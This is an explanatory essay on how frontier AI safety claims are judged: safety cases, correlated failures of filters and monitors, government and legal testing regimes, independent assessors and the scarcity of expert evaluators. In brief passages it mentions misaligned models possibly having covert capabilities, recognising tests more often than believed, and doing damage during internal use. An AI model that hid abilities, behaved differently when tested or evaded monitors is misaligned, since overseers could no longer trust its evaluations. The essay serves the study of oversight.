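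A score on a biology test describes what a model can do, but a safety case also has to explain why a particular use of the model is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways to argue this. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Only the first argument depends entirely on what the model can't do, and it gets harder to defend as models improve.

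A safety case also has to justify how it combines separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that, tested separately, a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a monitor catches 90% of them. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past both. If the monitor misses every request that the filter misses, the figure is one in 100. A safety case that assumed independence could therefore use accurate percentages and still be wrong by a factor of ten. A good one would have to show that the filter and monitor don't tend to fail on the same requests.

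Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already has much of this form. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Critics can dispute individual claims, which is much harder when a company publishes only its conclusion. But the company still writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation, which would leave that decision to someone outside the company.

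### A classified test in the United States

In June 2026, an executive order required US agencies to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of frontier models. Axios reported a deadline of 1 August. Under the process described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), if a model meets a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before selected "trusted partners" get the model. Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

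The agencies met the deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Early in September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued over the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

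Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, for the same reasons as with other dangerous tests, but keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify. Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that publishing live questions lets developers train on them, while publishing how a test works, who governs it and how its experts are chosen makes the testers more accountable without exposing any questions. By this reasoning, the White House could have published most of the framework and kept only the tasks and exact thresholds secret.

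The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Unlike a company, the agency doesn't profit from a release, but nobody outside it can catch its mistakes. The process also covers only cyber abilities, so even a perfect version would not have helped with the biology verdict on Mythos 5.2.

### What the law requires

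California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to TensorFeed's summary, developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Under the law, companies must therefore explain their method, but they largely choose their own tests and pass marks.

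Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for tests by qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for such evaluators and found none. But for abilities without an accepted test, what counts as "state of the art" may be a matter of expert opinion.

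OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process to meet both laws. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company. This partial coverage of internal models may leave a gap. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI has also backed two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

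### Ways to limit the evaluator's discretion

Before a test, evaluators can write down which result would change their decision. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they registered the main outcome of their laboratory trial in advance. Anthropic could likewise have announced that it would treat CB-2 as crossed if two of three graders gave any one report a feasibility score of at least 6 out of 10. Experts could then have criticised that cutoff before anyone had a stake in the answer. The company should still be able to overrule a badly chosen cutoff, as long as it explains why in public.

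People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is a number, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In September, the company reported that its measures didn't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Because METR's best estimate is just below the limit of 2 and its range extends above it, Anthropic still has room to choose whether to count the threshold as crossed.

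Outside panels have worked well in mathematics, where First Proof's referees graded proofs without knowing which system had written them. The review of Mythos 5.1 is a weaker example because it relied on public evidence. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards for the US government's test. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, and the assessment would add time and cost.

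Companies have given independent testers access, with mixed results. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, using ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR found the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. For its broader view, METR refers readers to the November assessment, which drew on much more internal information. That assessment didn't settle the dispute over the threshold, but it gave critics an outside estimate to compare with the company's own.

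OpenAI has begun a pilot that gives assessors closer access. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November). The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The publication rules will matter most if an assessor and the company disagree, but the pilot has hardly had time to test them.

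Companies can also commit to disclosing failures. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the company investigates every failed safeguard even if nobody was harmed. OpenAI has published incidents under this policy. But when staff disagree about publishing one, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents OpenAI has held back.

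### The shortage of qualified judges

All of these measures need people who can tell a workable plan from one that only sounds plausible. Esposito and Zhang argue that such people are inherently scarce. A good evaluator at the frontier needs deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, and an understanding of how AI models fail. In their view, ten thousand less expert evaluators can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because they would mostly write questions that the best models can already answer.

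The paper also gives a formula for how quickly a test has to be renewed:

next year's validity = (1 − decay) × this year's validity + renewal.

If a hypothetical test starts with a validity of 100 points and loses 30% a year, experts have to add 30 points each year to keep it level. If faster progress raises the loss to 60%, they have to add 60, so demand for experts could double while the supply stays the same.

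Esposito and Zhang's evidence on scarcity comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. More than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for the most difficult tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. These premiums support the claim that difficult evaluation is expensive, but they don't show how many more people could do the work with training. The company also benefits if clients believe its experts are rare.

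For weapons, the pool of judges is probably even smaller, because they may also need security clearance. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that two experts in chemical weapons defence probed that model for chemical risks and found it useful but incapable of novel insights. Their verdict may be right, but with only two judges, replacing one could change it. Adding outside panels would require more such experts, many of whom may already work for the companies or agencies that the panels are meant to check.

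### Expert judgement or self-grading?

The case for relying on experts is that they notice things nobody thought to score. The specialists who studied the Mythos 5.2 reports could see that a citation was only loosely relevant or that an "original" idea was a minor variation on existing work. An automated test might have missed both. Mowshowitz calls the method "vibes" but says it leads to good decisions most of the time. Companies also sometimes reach conclusions that create more work for them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards.

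Critics can reply that Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold, reworded it, weighed the evidence and stood to gain from the release. Esposito and Zhang expect firms to put more effort into shaping tests as more depends on the results, and a firm can do this without falsifying anything, by choosing what to test. Anthropic's run of close verdicts, all below the threshold, is consistent with either steady progress below a sensible threshold or a threshold that moves whenever a model gets near it.

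The Astra verdict is only weak evidence against this suspicion. Outsiders can test hacking themselves, as AISI later did, so OpenAI would have struggled to deny the ability for long. If Anthropic were wrong about CB-2, outsiders would find it much harder to prove.

The critics mainly object to who does the judging, which is little reason to prefer a saturated benchmark to a good expert. Anthropic could partly answer them by giving the Mythos 5.2 reports to a second, security-cleared panel that it did not choose, without telling the panel which model had helped write them. Similar feasibility scores from the two panels would be evidence that the verdict didn't depend on who picked the judges.
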